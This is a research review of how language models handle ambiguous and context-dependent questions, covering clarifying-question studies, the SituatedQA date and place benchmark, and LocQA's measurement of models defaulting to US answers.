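Su and Cardie suggest that training explains why models don't ask. Developers reward replies that human raters find helpful, and if raters prefer direct answers, models learn to give them even when a question is ambiguous. But Su and Cardie didn't test this explanation, either by comparing models before and after such training or by examining what raters preferred. Their judgement prompt also told the models what to look for and asked them to list the possible readings, while the answering prompt didn't. When answering, the models may have missed the other readings rather than recognised them without mentioning them.

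Other research shows that rewards can change how often a model asks. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B in conversations with a simulated user. The model could give one answer, give several, or ask a question. Its reward was

*R* = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer),

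where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the costs α and β and told the model their values. After training, it adjusted its behaviour to them, and it could also do so for values it hadn't seen before. Untrained models failed to adjust even when the prompt explained the reward and had them reason about it first. This makes Su and Cardie's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that commercial models avoid questions because of their rewards.

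A rater who sees only the next reply may well prefer an answer, since a clarifying question doesn't yet give the user anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore simulated the rest of the exchange, including the user's response to the clarifying question, and preferred the reply that led to the answer the user expected. They broke ties in favour of the direct answer so that models wouldn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

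A model may also fail to ask because it knows only one of the answers. Sterling Holloway voices the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and Scarlett Johansson voices it in the 2016 film. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that knows only the later film has no second answer to choose from. Su and Cardie's results suggest that such gaps are common. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the disambiguated questions correctly but got every reading right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

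Tang and colleagues propose that a model should ask if it knows at least two of the answers, answer if it knows one, and decline if it knows none. In their tests, putting this rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify, answer or decline. The rule also suits closed-book models better than systems that can search. If a system that can search recognises that a question could refer to two films but knows the cast of only one, it can still ask which film the user means and look up the answer.

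### When a direct answer is better

Clarifying questions take up the user's time, so asking one isn't justified for every ambiguous question. Someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill could mean the Canadian or Australian one, but as Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) note in *From Answers to Interpretations*, the American bill is usually the more likely reading.

Under the reward used by Berant and colleagues, whether a model should ask depends on how likely each reading is and on α, the penalty for asking. Suppose a model knows the answer under every reading, and one reading has a 90% chance of being the intended one. If answer length is ignored, a direct answer has an expected score of 90 and a clarifying question scores 100 − α, so asking is worthwhile only if α is below 10. With four equally likely readings, a direct answer has an expected score of 25, so asking is worthwhile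 if α is below 75.

Sometimes all the answers fit in one reply. Giving both release dates for the Harry Potter film takes a few extra words and saves the user a turn. Under the reward, *m* extra words that raise expected accuracy by δ points are worth including when β × *m* is less than δ. Berant and colleagues point out that a long list is less convenient on a small screen or in a spoken reply. In the CAmbigNQ comparison, more people preferred a clarifying question to a list, so the better choice also depends on the user.

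A question may also have several readings that lead to the same answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The user then doesn't have to choose a reading to get the first answer, though the distinction could matter for a follow-up question.

AmbigQA is poorly suited to judging when a model should ask for clarification because it doesn't record how likely each reading is. Berant and colleagues treated the readings as equally likely, which overstates the usefulness of asking when a question has an obvious default. They also found implausible readings in the data and kept only questions on which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human label. When building a test of clarifying questions from other datasets for *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues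 (2026) went further and removed questions with one overwhelmingly dominant reading and those for which clarification wouldn't change the answer.

### Varied answers as a sign of ambiguity

A system that asks for clarification only when necessary needs a way to detect ambiguity. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. If a model asked for the capital of Georgia answers Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, the question probably has two readings.

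But a model's answers can vary for reasons other than ambiguity. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. An open-ended question, such as how to organise a desk, has many good answers under a single reading. Answers to "Where is the Colosseum?" may include Rome, Italy and Europe, which are all true. Answers to an ambiguous question can also vary too little. For example, a model that knows only one *Jungle Book* film may name the same actor every time.

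Nahum and colleagues tested how much the answering model's knowledge matters. They generated a fixed set of disambiguated questions, had different models answer them, and scored the original question's ambiguity by how much the answers varied. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than an unambiguous one, where guessing gives 50%. On AmbigQA, replacing the larger Claude 4.5 model with the smaller one lowered AUROC by as much as 4.2 points. The drop must have come from the answering model, because the questions and their readings stayed the same.

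Lee, Park and colleagues therefore check whether the answers conflict. Their system, ARCHIVE, has a language model generate up to ten different answers. A second model compares every pair and estimates whether one answer implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. For example, Tbilisi and Atlanta contradict each other, but Rome and Italy don't. A small classifier then uses the pattern of these relations, together with the question, to decide whether the question is ambiguous.

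They also separate ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that takes knowledge to see. Anyone can tell that "who sings this" lacks a song, but the questions about Georgia and about Clay Matthews's sacks look complete. None of the AmbigNQ questions they kept was visibly ambiguous, so a model can't do well on AmbigQA just by spotting badly formed questions.

They compared detection methods on 218 factual questions without passages. These are the F1 scores with Qwen2.5-14B:

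| Method | F1, ambiguous | F1, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, and see whether the reply mentions ambiguity | 3.7 | 68.8 |
| Answer, then judge whether the question was ambiguous | 34.5 | 72.4 |
| Share of samples giving the most common answer | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Overall spread of the sampled answers | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Spread of simulated replies to a clarifying question (Intent-Sim) | 48.7 | 15.9 |
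| ARCHIVE | 61.3 | 85.7 |

The two methods based on varied answers classified nearly every question as ambiguous, partly because they counted rephrasings of the same answer as different answers. They still got an F1 of 49.7 on ambiguous questions, so ARCHIVE's 61.3 is less impressive than it may seem. ARCHIVE was also trained on questions labelled under the same definition of ambiguity as the test, an advantage most of the other methods lacked.

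Visible ambiguity appears much easier to detect than ambiguity that takes knowledge to see. When ARCHIVE sorted questions into finer categories, with passages where available, its F1 was 99.8 for the first kind and 65.9 for the second. However, every visibly ambiguous question came from one collection of web searches, and 94% of the questions in that collection were visibly ambiguous. The classifier may have learned to recognise both missing information and the style of a web search.

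Newer models still have difficulty detecting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. When Nahum and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly about ambiguity, its AUROC was 66.7%. Having it answer several disambiguated versions of each question and comparing the answers raised this to 72.0%. Grouping the disambiguated questions by meaning, without answering them, reached 71.5% and used less than a quarter as much generated text.

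### Conversations with a simulated user

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested models in conversations of up to ten turns. They used 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and held a separate conversation for each reading, 3,649 in all. GPT-5 played the user, who had that reading in mind. The user corrected the model if it assumed a different reading and answered if it asked a relevant question. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement.

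The researchers counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, with a smaller penalty for irrelevant questions early in the conversation. A "clean" conversation had none of these faults. The two newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4:

| Model and method | Correct in the end | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean |
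|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no guidance | 65.1% | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no guidance | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4, considers whether to ask | 65.7% | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Intent-Sim | 62.0% | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4, always asks | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, revised instructions | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

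Without guidance, both models usually answered straight away, although the prompt included an example of a clarifying question. Their rates of clean conversations were close to what a model that never asks would achieve. With an average of 3.2 readings per question, such a model would pick the user's reading in about 31% of conversations. Some clean conversations may have included a useful question, but these rates are little evidence that the models usually found out what the user meant before answering.

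Telling GPT-5.4 to clarify every ambiguity cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but the conversations became more than twice as long and final accuracy fell by almost four points. The model often asked about things the user had already settled. In one case, the user explained that "why" referred to capability, not motivation, and the model kept asking about finer kinds of capability.

To revise the instructions, Dutta and colleagues used GitHub Copilot to look for recurring mistakes in 600 GPT-5.4 conversations from three test sets, including AmbigQA. Under the resulting rules, the model should ask about all genuine ambiguities at once, accept the user's reply as final, and not assume the best-known reading. The share of clean conversations rose to 39.5%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

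The revised instructions also told the model that every question would be ambiguous, which was true in this test. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would avoid needless clarifying questions when most users' questions are clear. The prompt asked for a final answer of one or two words, so the test also didn't allow for replies that list several answers. Dutta and colleagues would count each answer in such a list as a separate assumption, even where a short list would serve the user best.

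The simulated user also makes guessing look safer than it is. It always notices when the model has assumed the wrong reading and explains the intended one, so the model gets another chance. A person who wants to know who voiced the snake in the 1967 film and gets the answer "Scarlett Johansson" may not realise that the answer is for a different film.

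## SituatedQA: the same question asked at different dates and places

Zhang and Choi's SituatedQA supplies the missing context, either a date or a place but never both, and checks whether the model's answer fits it. In tests of clarifying questions, the model has to find out what the user means.

### Two tasks

In the first task, a system has to decide whether the answer to a question depends on the date or the place. "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft?" depends on the date because the women's basketball league holds a draft every year. "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" depends on the place because the answer is first in Tokyo and third in Shanghai. "What's the biggest country in Europe excluding Russia?" depends on neither.

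In the second task, the system receives a question with a date or place and has to give the answer that is correct in that context. For the draft question and the year 2017, the correct answer is Kelsey Plum. Zhang and Choi score this task by exact match.

Testing dates and places separately makes errors easier to interpret, but some questions depend on both. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) gave eight open models the time in one city and asked for the time there some hours later, or for the current time in another city. Llama 3 70B answered almost all of the same-city questions correctly, but only 56.1% of those about another city.

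### Voting on whether the answer depends on context

Zhang and Choi took English questions from NQ-Open, WebQuestions, TyDi QA and MS MARCO. For each question, three crowdworkers voted yes, maybe or no on whether the answer depended on the date. Two yes votes or two no votes settled the label. Zhang and Choi discarded questions with a three-way split or a majority for maybe, about 11% of the data. Most of these were vague, such as "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?"

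SituatedQA used the same procedure for places, but the questions had to be created first because the original datasets contained few that depended on an unstated place. The datasets' annotators had often rejected such questions as ambiguous, whereas they had usually accepted questions that depended on the date and given the answer current at the time.

| | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a yes or no label | 8,972 | 2,395 |
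| Share that depend on context (training, development, test) | 36%, 32%, 28% | 46%, 42%, 37% |
| Agreement on the label (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Examples with a context and an answer (training, development, test) | 6,009, 3,423, 2,795 | 3,548, 1,398, 505 |
| Agreement when checking those answers (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Fleiss's kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so these workers agreed moderately well. Some of their disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the questions. For example, the workers split over "When were electric trains introduced", which may refer to the first electric trains anywhere or the first in a particular country.

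The shares in the table are higher than in ordinary search questions because Zhang and Choi chose to include many questions with answers in Wikipedia tables. They had noticed in a pilot that these answers change more often than answers found in paragraphs. In the training data, 41.6% of the votes on these questions were "yes", compared with 11.1% for Natural Questions items with answers in paragraphs. They estimate that roughly 16.5% of all NQ-Open questions depend on context.

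### Start, Sampled and Static examples

To collect answers for different dates, Zhang and Choi used only questions from NQ-Open. Workers searched a copy of Wikipedia from 20 February 2021 and wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous answer, and the dates when each began and ended. For a question about who is prime minister of the United Kingdom, the timeline would be:

13 July 2016 → 24 July 2019: Theresa May; 24 July 2019 → present: Boris Johnson.

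Zhang and Choi then made three types of example:

| Type | Date that goes with the question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The date on which an answer became correct | Prime minister, 24 July 2019: Boris Johnson |
| Sampled | Up to two random dates while an answer was correct | Prime minister, 6 May 2020: Boris Johnson |
| Static | One random date, for a question whose answer doesn't change | Composer for the first Harry Potter film, 2019: John Williams |

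Start examples imitate the questions people ask about something that has just changed. The dataset includes Static examples because real users also ask questions whose answers don't depend on the date, and an irrelevant date shouldn't mislead a system. The test set has 923 Start, 1,472 Sampled and 400 Static examples.

Some workers recorded only years, which causes a problem for Start examples. If a timeline has Johnson starting in 2019, only Johnson counts as the correct prime minister as of 2019, although May held the office for more than half of that year. The timelines are also too short to test some earlier dates. David Cameron, May's predecessor, would be the right answer for a date in 2015, but the two-answer timeline doesn't go back that far.

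A second worker reviewed the answers in the development and test sets, but nobody reviewed the training timelines. The reviewers judged 70% of the dated answers and 85% of the place answers correct. Zhang and Choi compared their answers for 2018 with the original Natural Questions answers from that year, and only about 40% matched exactly. Of 50 mismatches they examined, 70% came from ambiguous questions or different ways of writing the same answer, 18% from inconsistencies in Natural Questions and 12% from mistakes in the new annotations.

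### Questions with the place removed

Zhang and Choi made questions that depend on a place by deleting the place name from NQ-Open questions. One program found the place names, and another analysed the grammar to determine what else to delete. If the name follows a preposition, both are deleted, so "When was the last time states were created in Nigeria?" would lose "in Nigeria". If the name modifies a noun, as in "the Texas governor", only the name is deleted. If the name is the subject of the sentence, "we" replaces it, so a question about Tokyo's rank among the world's cities would become "Where do we rank?" The researchers skipped questions that named several places or had three words or fewer left after the deletion.

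After the vote on whether a shortened question depends on place, workers received the question with its original place and answer. They checked that answer and added up to two more places, with the answer for each. This produced the development and test sets.

The training set took less work to build. The researchers used their best classifier from the first task to pick out NQ-Open questions that depend on a place, and they kept only the original place and answer for each. Because no question is paired with a second place and answer, a model trained on this set can learn what a question with a place looks like, but it isn't directly trained to change its answer when the place changes.

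### Recognising which answers change

The first task was fairly easy, even for the models of 2021. Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to classify questions from their wording alone. Its larger version labelled 93.8% of the test questions correctly for dates and 80.7% for places. New annotators, who labelled 50 questions of each kind, were correct on 94.0% and 84.0%. Labelling every question "no" would be correct for about 72% and 63%.

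This is much better than the 67% that a similar classifier achieved at recognising ambiguous questions in AmbigNQ. A person may need detailed knowledge to see that an answer has changed, as with the capital of Kazakhstan, but topics and phrasing probably give BERT enough clues in most cases. The answers to questions about records, officeholders and the latest season of a series usually depend on the date, and one can recognise this without knowing the answers. The deletion of places can't have revealed the labels, because it was applied to every question in the place task.

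*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) extends the yes-or-no task to how recent an answer needs to be. Language models do worse when the required recency depends on the context, and worse still when the answer changes often.

The information also seems to be available inside newer models. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B while the models processed SituatedQA questions. The classifiers separated questions without context from questions with context with 94.1% to 97.1% accuracy. However, the questions with context are the same questions with a date or place added, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the added phrase, without representing whether the answer depends on the date or place.

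Zhang, Duan and colleagues offer some evidence against that explanation. They trained classifiers on SituatedQA using only one to three neurons. These classifiers labelled between 88.7% and 96.0% of 1,000 TriviaQA quiz questions as clear, although those questions don't follow the same template. But quiz questions tend to be long and detailed, which may resemble an added phrase. A cleaner test would compare date-dependent questions with static questions of similar length, with no date mentioned in either.

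The researchers also altered the same neurons while the models were answering. Changing three neurons in Llama made it refuse or ask for clarification on 50.4% of the context-free SituatedQA questions it had previously answered. Changing all the neurons in the layer raised this to 93.2%. They didn't report how the same change affects responses to clear questions, so it may make the model generally more reluctant to answer.

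### Answering for a stated date or place

For the second task, Zhang and Choi tested the search system DPR and the closed-book model BART-large, both already trained to answer NQ-Open questions. DPR searched a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021.

They ran each model in three ways. In the first, the model received only the question, so it had to give the same answer for every date or place. In the second, they added the context to the end of the question with a phrase like "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". In the third, they also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on SituatedQA's own examples with these phrases. These are the exact match scores on the test set, in per cent:

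| Model and input | Static | Sampled | Start | All dates | Common places | Rare places | All places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, question only | 44.2 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| DPR, context added | 28.8 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 25.0 |
| DPR, context added and fine-tuned | 39.8 | 17.2 | 24.9 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| BART, question only | 27.2 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
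| BART, context added | 19.5 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| BART, context added and fine-tuned | 26.0 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 21.5 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| People | | | | 57.0 | | | 34.0 |

Adding the place quadrupled DPR's score and doubled BART's. Adding the date lowered both models' overall scores, mainly because they did worse on static questions, whose correct answers didn't depend on the date. By Zhang and Choi's own figures, DPR fell 15.4 points on these questions, from 44.2% to 28.8%, and BART fell 7.7 points, yet they write that BART, the closed-book model, was affected most.

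Some of DPR's loss came from its search, which placed the correct answer in the top 50 passages for 77.2% of static questions without the date but only 71.2% with it. The rest presumably arose because the answer ranked lower among those passages, or because the part of DPR that reads them chose a different answer. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models could learn to ignore an irrelevant date.

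With the static questions excluded, adding the date raised DPR's score on the date questions from 15.3% to 16.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 20.2%. BART's score fell from 14.4% to 13.7% with the date added, then rose to 17.0% with fine-tuning. Adding the date therefore helped DPR a little on these questions, but far less than adding the place did on the place questions.

A place counts as common if it appears at least five times in the dataset. With the place added to the question, DPR scored 5.4 points lower on rare places than on common ones, and BART scored 10 points lower. DPR has an advantage on unfamiliar places because it can look them up, while BART relies on what it learned in training. Fine-tuning reduced DPR's gap to 2.9 points but hardly changed BART's.

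The human scores are low because Zhang and Choi, who answered 100 examples of each kind themselves, often lost credit for choosing another reading of an ambiguous question or writing a correct answer differently. They scored only 34% on the place questions because more than half of the answers are dates or other expressions of time, which can be written in several ways. DPR's 26.5% doesn't show that it was nearly as good as a person. A model trained on thousands of NQ-Open answers may well have learned their usual date format, which would raise its score without making it better at finding the facts.

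### Right for the stated context or for another one

A wrong answer in these tests may reflect ignorance, or it may be correct for a different date or place. Zhang and Choi separated the two cases by scoring each answer twice. Under the first score, an answer is correct only if it fits the stated context. Under the second, it is correct if it fits any context the annotators recorded for the question. Dividing the first score by the second gives the share of answers correct in any recorded context that are also correct in the stated one.

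For example, when DPR was given only the question, its answer was right for some recorded place in about 114 of the 505 examples, but only 31 of these answers (27%) were right for the place asked about. With the place added, about 155 answers were right for some recorded place, and about 126 of these (81%) were right for the place asked about.

| Model and input | Dates: stated, any | Ratio | Ratio without Static | Places: stated, any | Ratio |
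|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, question only | 19.4, 28.1 | 69% | 60% | 6.1, 22.6 | 27% |
| DPR, context added | 18.6, 26.4 | 70% | 65% | 25.0, 30.7 | 81% |
| DPR, context added and fine-tuned | 23.0, 29.7 | 77% | 72% | 26.5, 32.3 | 82% |
| BART, question only | 16.2, 24.0 | 68% | 61% | 7.1, 25.1 | 28% |
| BART, context added | 14.5, 19.9 | 73% | 68% | 14.5, 22.6 | 64% |
| BART, context added and fine-tuned | 18.3, 25.9 | 71% | 66% | 16.8, 24.4 | 69% |

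For dates, DPR's ratio was 69% when the model was not given the date and 70% when the date was in the question. Static questions inflate both figures because they have only one answer, so any correct answer is also correct for the stated date. Without the 400 Static examples, the ratios are 60% and 65%.

DPR reached a ratio of 60% for dates without having a date to use. It gave one answer per question, often the current one, which happened to fit many of the dates. The ratio for the question alone is therefore the baseline for a model that ignores context. This baseline is lower for places because each place question can have more answers, so a fixed answer fits a smaller share of the examples. DPR rose 54 points above its baseline for places but only 5 points above it for dates, or 12 points after fine-tuning.

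A higher ratio isn't always an improvement. BART's ratio for dates rose from 61% to 68% when it received the date, but it gave fewer answers that were right for the stated date and many fewer that were right for any date. Adding the date seems to have made it worse at the questions in general. The ratio also leaves out answers from contexts that nobody recorded. If a model names the prime minister before last and that answer wasn't recorded, it counts as wrong under both scores, even though the mistake is about the date.

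### Why dates helped less than places

The place questions came from searches that named a place, so putting "in Nigeria" back often produces something close to the original search. A passage that answers such a question is also likely to mention Nigeria. But few people end a search with "as of 2017", and a passage may give the right answer for 2017 without mentioning that year.

The difference between Start and Sampled examples fits this explanation. Adding the date raised DPR's score by 4.3 points on Start examples and lowered it by 0.1 on Sampled ones. BART's score rose by 2.8 points on Start examples and fell by 2.9 on Sampled ones. The date of a Start example is the day or year when something changed, so an article on the subject probably contains it. A Sampled date usually falls between two changes. To use it, a model has to infer, for example, that Boris Johnson was prime minister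 on 6 May 2020 because he took office in July 2019 and hadn't yet left.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG*, tested this weakness in newer search systems. They changed the time specifiers in SituatedQA questions so that the answer stayed the same but the date no longer matched the one in the relevant passage. They then used a system built on Google's Gemma to rank Wikipedia passages for each question. The top passage contained the answer for 85.8% of the original questions and 54.7% of the changed ones. For 45.0% of the original questions and 20.3% of the changed ones, the top passage was one that annotators had marked as evidence.

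One changed question asks which pair of teammates had hit the most home runs in one season as of 1988. The Gemma system chose a passage that mentions 1988 but describes a record held by a father and son. The right passage is about two players who hit 115 home runs between them in 1961. A search system that looks for "1988" will miss this passage, although a record set in 1961 could still stand in 1988.

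In response, Zhang, Xue and colleagues built MRAG, which handles the date separately. A language model splits the question into its subject and its time condition, and the system searches for the subject alone. It breaks the best passages into sentences and summarises some of them. It then scores each sentence on how well it matches the subject and on whether its date satisfies the condition, and multiplies the two scores to decide the ranking. This raised the share of changed SituatedQA questions with marked evidence among the top five passages from 45.3% to 59.2%. With five passages from MRAG, Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, up from 60.0% with the older search.

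Finding the right passage isn't always the main problem, however. In the original 2021 test with dates added, DPR's top 50 passages contained the correct answer for 72.4% of the examples, but DPR answered only 18.6% correctly. An answer can appear in a passage by coincidence, so 72.4% overstates how often DPR had real evidence. Still, when passages contain several past answers, the reader model must also choose between them.

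### Previous answers and updated facts

Zhang and Choi also tried a simpler way of referring to the past. They asked each question as it was to get the current answer, and with "previously" in front to get the previous one. DPR gave the right current answer 19.5% of the time but the right previous answer only 6.4% of the time. Without "previously", it gave the previous answer 6.2% of the time, a difference of about one question out of 373. Adding the word raised BART's score on previous answers from 4.0% to 4.8%. Fine-tuning helped more, raising DPR to 11.3% and BART to 8.0%, but both remained much better at current answers.

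A separate test used questions with no date, for which the right answer was the one current in February 2021. Zhang and Choi divided these into 267 "stable" questions, whose answers had stayed the same since 2018, and 209 "updated" ones, whose answers had changed. They chose 2018 because Natural Questions dates from that year. BART's training text went up to February 2019, while DPR could use a newer copy of Wikipedia.

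| Model | Latest text available | Stable | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| DPR | February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| DPR, fine-tuned | February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| BART | February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |
| BART, fine-tuned | February 2019 | 28.1% | 6.7% |

The newer Wikipedia reduced the gap between stable and updated questions from about 20 points to 15. Fine-tuning on newer answers reduced it to 11. Replacing the documents alone did not keep the system current on most updated facts, although developers had hoped it would.

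Switching from the 2018 Wikipedia to the 2021 version improved DPR's search much more than its answers. The share of questions whose updated answer appeared in the top 50 passages rose from 35.4% to 60.3%, but accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. DPR's reader was trained on questions and answers collected in 2018 and may have continued to favour answers that were true then.

The remaining gap may also have other causes. Questions whose answers changed between 2018 and 2021 are more likely to be about things that change often, such as sports results and television seasons, and these may be harder to answer at any time. Zhang and Choi could have checked this by asking the updated questions with the 2018 Wikipedia and accepting the 2018 answers, but they don't report such a test. The 15 points are therefore an upper estimate of how much DPR lost by being out of date.

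### Results from newer models

No paper appears to report how models released in 2025 or 2026 perform on SituatedQA's original test set. Wizwand, a website that collects test results, lists an accuracy of 44.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 on its page *Open-Domain QA on SituatedQA Nq=300*. The name suggests a selection of 300 questions, but the entry doesn't specify which ones, whether the model received the date or place, or how the answers were scored, so the figure can't be compared with the 2021 results.

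The closest documented figures are for the changed questions in *MRAG*. Without documents, GPT-4o mini answered 54.2% of them correctly by exact match, Llama 3.1 8B 42.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 59.0%. When the 70B model reasoned step by step, it reached 69.0%, slightly more than the 67.0% it got with 20 passages from an ordinary search. It did best, at 72.2%, with MRAG's search and a step in which it assessed the passages.

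These scores are far above DPR's 23.0% from 2021, even though the time specifiers are harder. Part of the difference must come from the questions. The annotators kept only questions with dated evidence they could find in Wikipedia, and they rewrote awkward wording, which will have removed many ambiguous or wrongly labelled items. The models were also given ten example questions and answers first, which helps with the expected format. Zhang, Xue and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were right for another date, so we can't tell from the scores whether the ratio for dates has improved.

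Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested how models perform when questions are given all their missing context. A small language model identified the incomplete questions in a sample of 1,000 from Natural Questions, and a larger one rewrote them. Word-level F1 rose from 37.0% to 57.3% for GPT-4o and from 38.8% to 50.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are an upper limit, because the model that rewrote the questions had seen the reference answers and could add whatever details led to them. Each question also received only one context, so a model that assumed that context by default would also do well.

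A stricter test is to pose the same question for two places and require the model to change its answer. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) does this with LocalNewsQA, which includes 1,700 multiple-choice questions that don't name a country. Each question is paired with two countries that have different correct answers. For example, when the school year starts depends on whether the user is in the United States or Australia. One score counts a pair as a success only if the model's preference between the two answers moves in the right direction for both countries. A model that ignores the country gets zero on this score, whereas in SituatedQA its default answer would still earn some credit.

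Mukherjee and colleagues used this to study small models that they trained on news articles. Some models trained on each article's web address, country and continent as well as its text, and others on the text alone. The added information helped a little. When the country came with the question, models with 3 billion parameters changed their preference correctly in 24.1% of pairs if they had trained with this information and 21.4% if they hadn't. For models with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Commercial models are much larger and may do considerably better.

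### The United States as a default

To find out which places DPR and BART default to, Zhang and Choi gave them place-dependent questions without naming a place and checked which places the answers were correct for. DPR correctly answered 23.8% of the 42 examples about the United States, 10.0% of the 20 about India, 5.9% of those about other common places, and 2.9% of those about rare places. Zhang and Choi concluded that the models were heavily biased towards the United States and India.

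The evidence that DPR defaults to the United States is reasonably good, since the country accounts for only 8% of the examples but about 10 of DPR's 31 correct answers. For India, 10.0% means two correct answers out of 20, which is too few to establish a bias. DPR may also have been more accurate on questions about the United States, as it gets credit only when it both defaults to the right country and answers correctly for that country. A more direct way to measure the default is to ask questions without a place and record which country each answer fits, as *Location Not Found* (2026) does with recent models in 12 languages.

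## The country and year a model assumes when none is given

The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. A question in Spanish that names Spain tests whether a model knows Spain's number, while one that names no country shows which country the model assumes. A model may know that Spain uses 112 and still answer "911" when no country is given, and a test that always names the country can't detect this.

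Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between the local answers models can give and those they give unprompted. GPT-4o answered orange when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but gave the locally correct answer, green, when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. They also gave seven models two-choice questions about several countries. The models usually scored at least 10 points higher when an English question included "I live in" and the country than when the question's language was the only hint of the country. Some of this difference may come from the models' weaker command of the other languages, since the two versions differed in language as well as context.

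### How LocQA leaves out the country

*Location Not Found* introduces LocQA, a dataset of 44 questions on topics such as the currency, the retirement age and the shape of a stop sign. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. They avoided words that would reveal a country. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" means the Israeli one.

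The dataset includes 20 countries for Spanish, seven each for English and French, and one each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. Each of its 49 "locales" pairs a language with a country, so the United States appears under both English and Spanish. Each locale has 44 answers, for a total of 2,156 items, but models are given only 528 questions because countries that share a language also share the question wording.

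The researchers asked 32 models these questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, with no instructions or examples. All 32 are older than the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 32, also judged the replies by noting which reference answers each reply gave as correct.

### Measuring the lean towards the United States

For each language other than English, the US bias is

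*B* = *P*(observed) − *P*(expected).

The observed frequency is the share of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. The expected frequency is how often the US answer would come up if each reply gave the correct answer for one of the language's countries, picked at random. The final score is the average over the 11 languages.

Subtracting the expected frequency matters because countries often share answers. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may have assumed either country. The dataset counts two countries for Indonesian, Indonesia and Malaysia. If both have a limit of 21, the observed and expected frequencies are both 1, and the question adds nothing to the bias. If Malaysia's limit were 18, the expected frequency would be 0.5, and the same answer would add 0.5. Without the subtraction, the answer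 would add 1 even if every country had the same limit.

On average, the models gave the US answer in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, so the mean bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The lean towards the United States that Zhang and Choi found in 2021 also appears in much newer models and in languages other than English.

The score depends partly on how many answers a model gives, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles these questions well. A model that always asked which country the user meant would never give the US answer and would score −0.26. A model that listed the correct answer for every country would score above 0. This is clearest in Spanish, where the United States is one of the 20 countries, so a complete list always includes the US answer.

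An average of 18.2% of replies contained no reference answer, ranging from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave fewer answers tended to have lower bias scores, but the models' ranking stayed similar when the researchers excluded the replies without a reference answer, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

### Adding the US answer or replacing the local one

The researchers sorted the replies that referred to the United States by what they did with the local answer:

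| Type of reply | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model lists Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Prefers an answer that the US shares with only some of the language's countries | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain |
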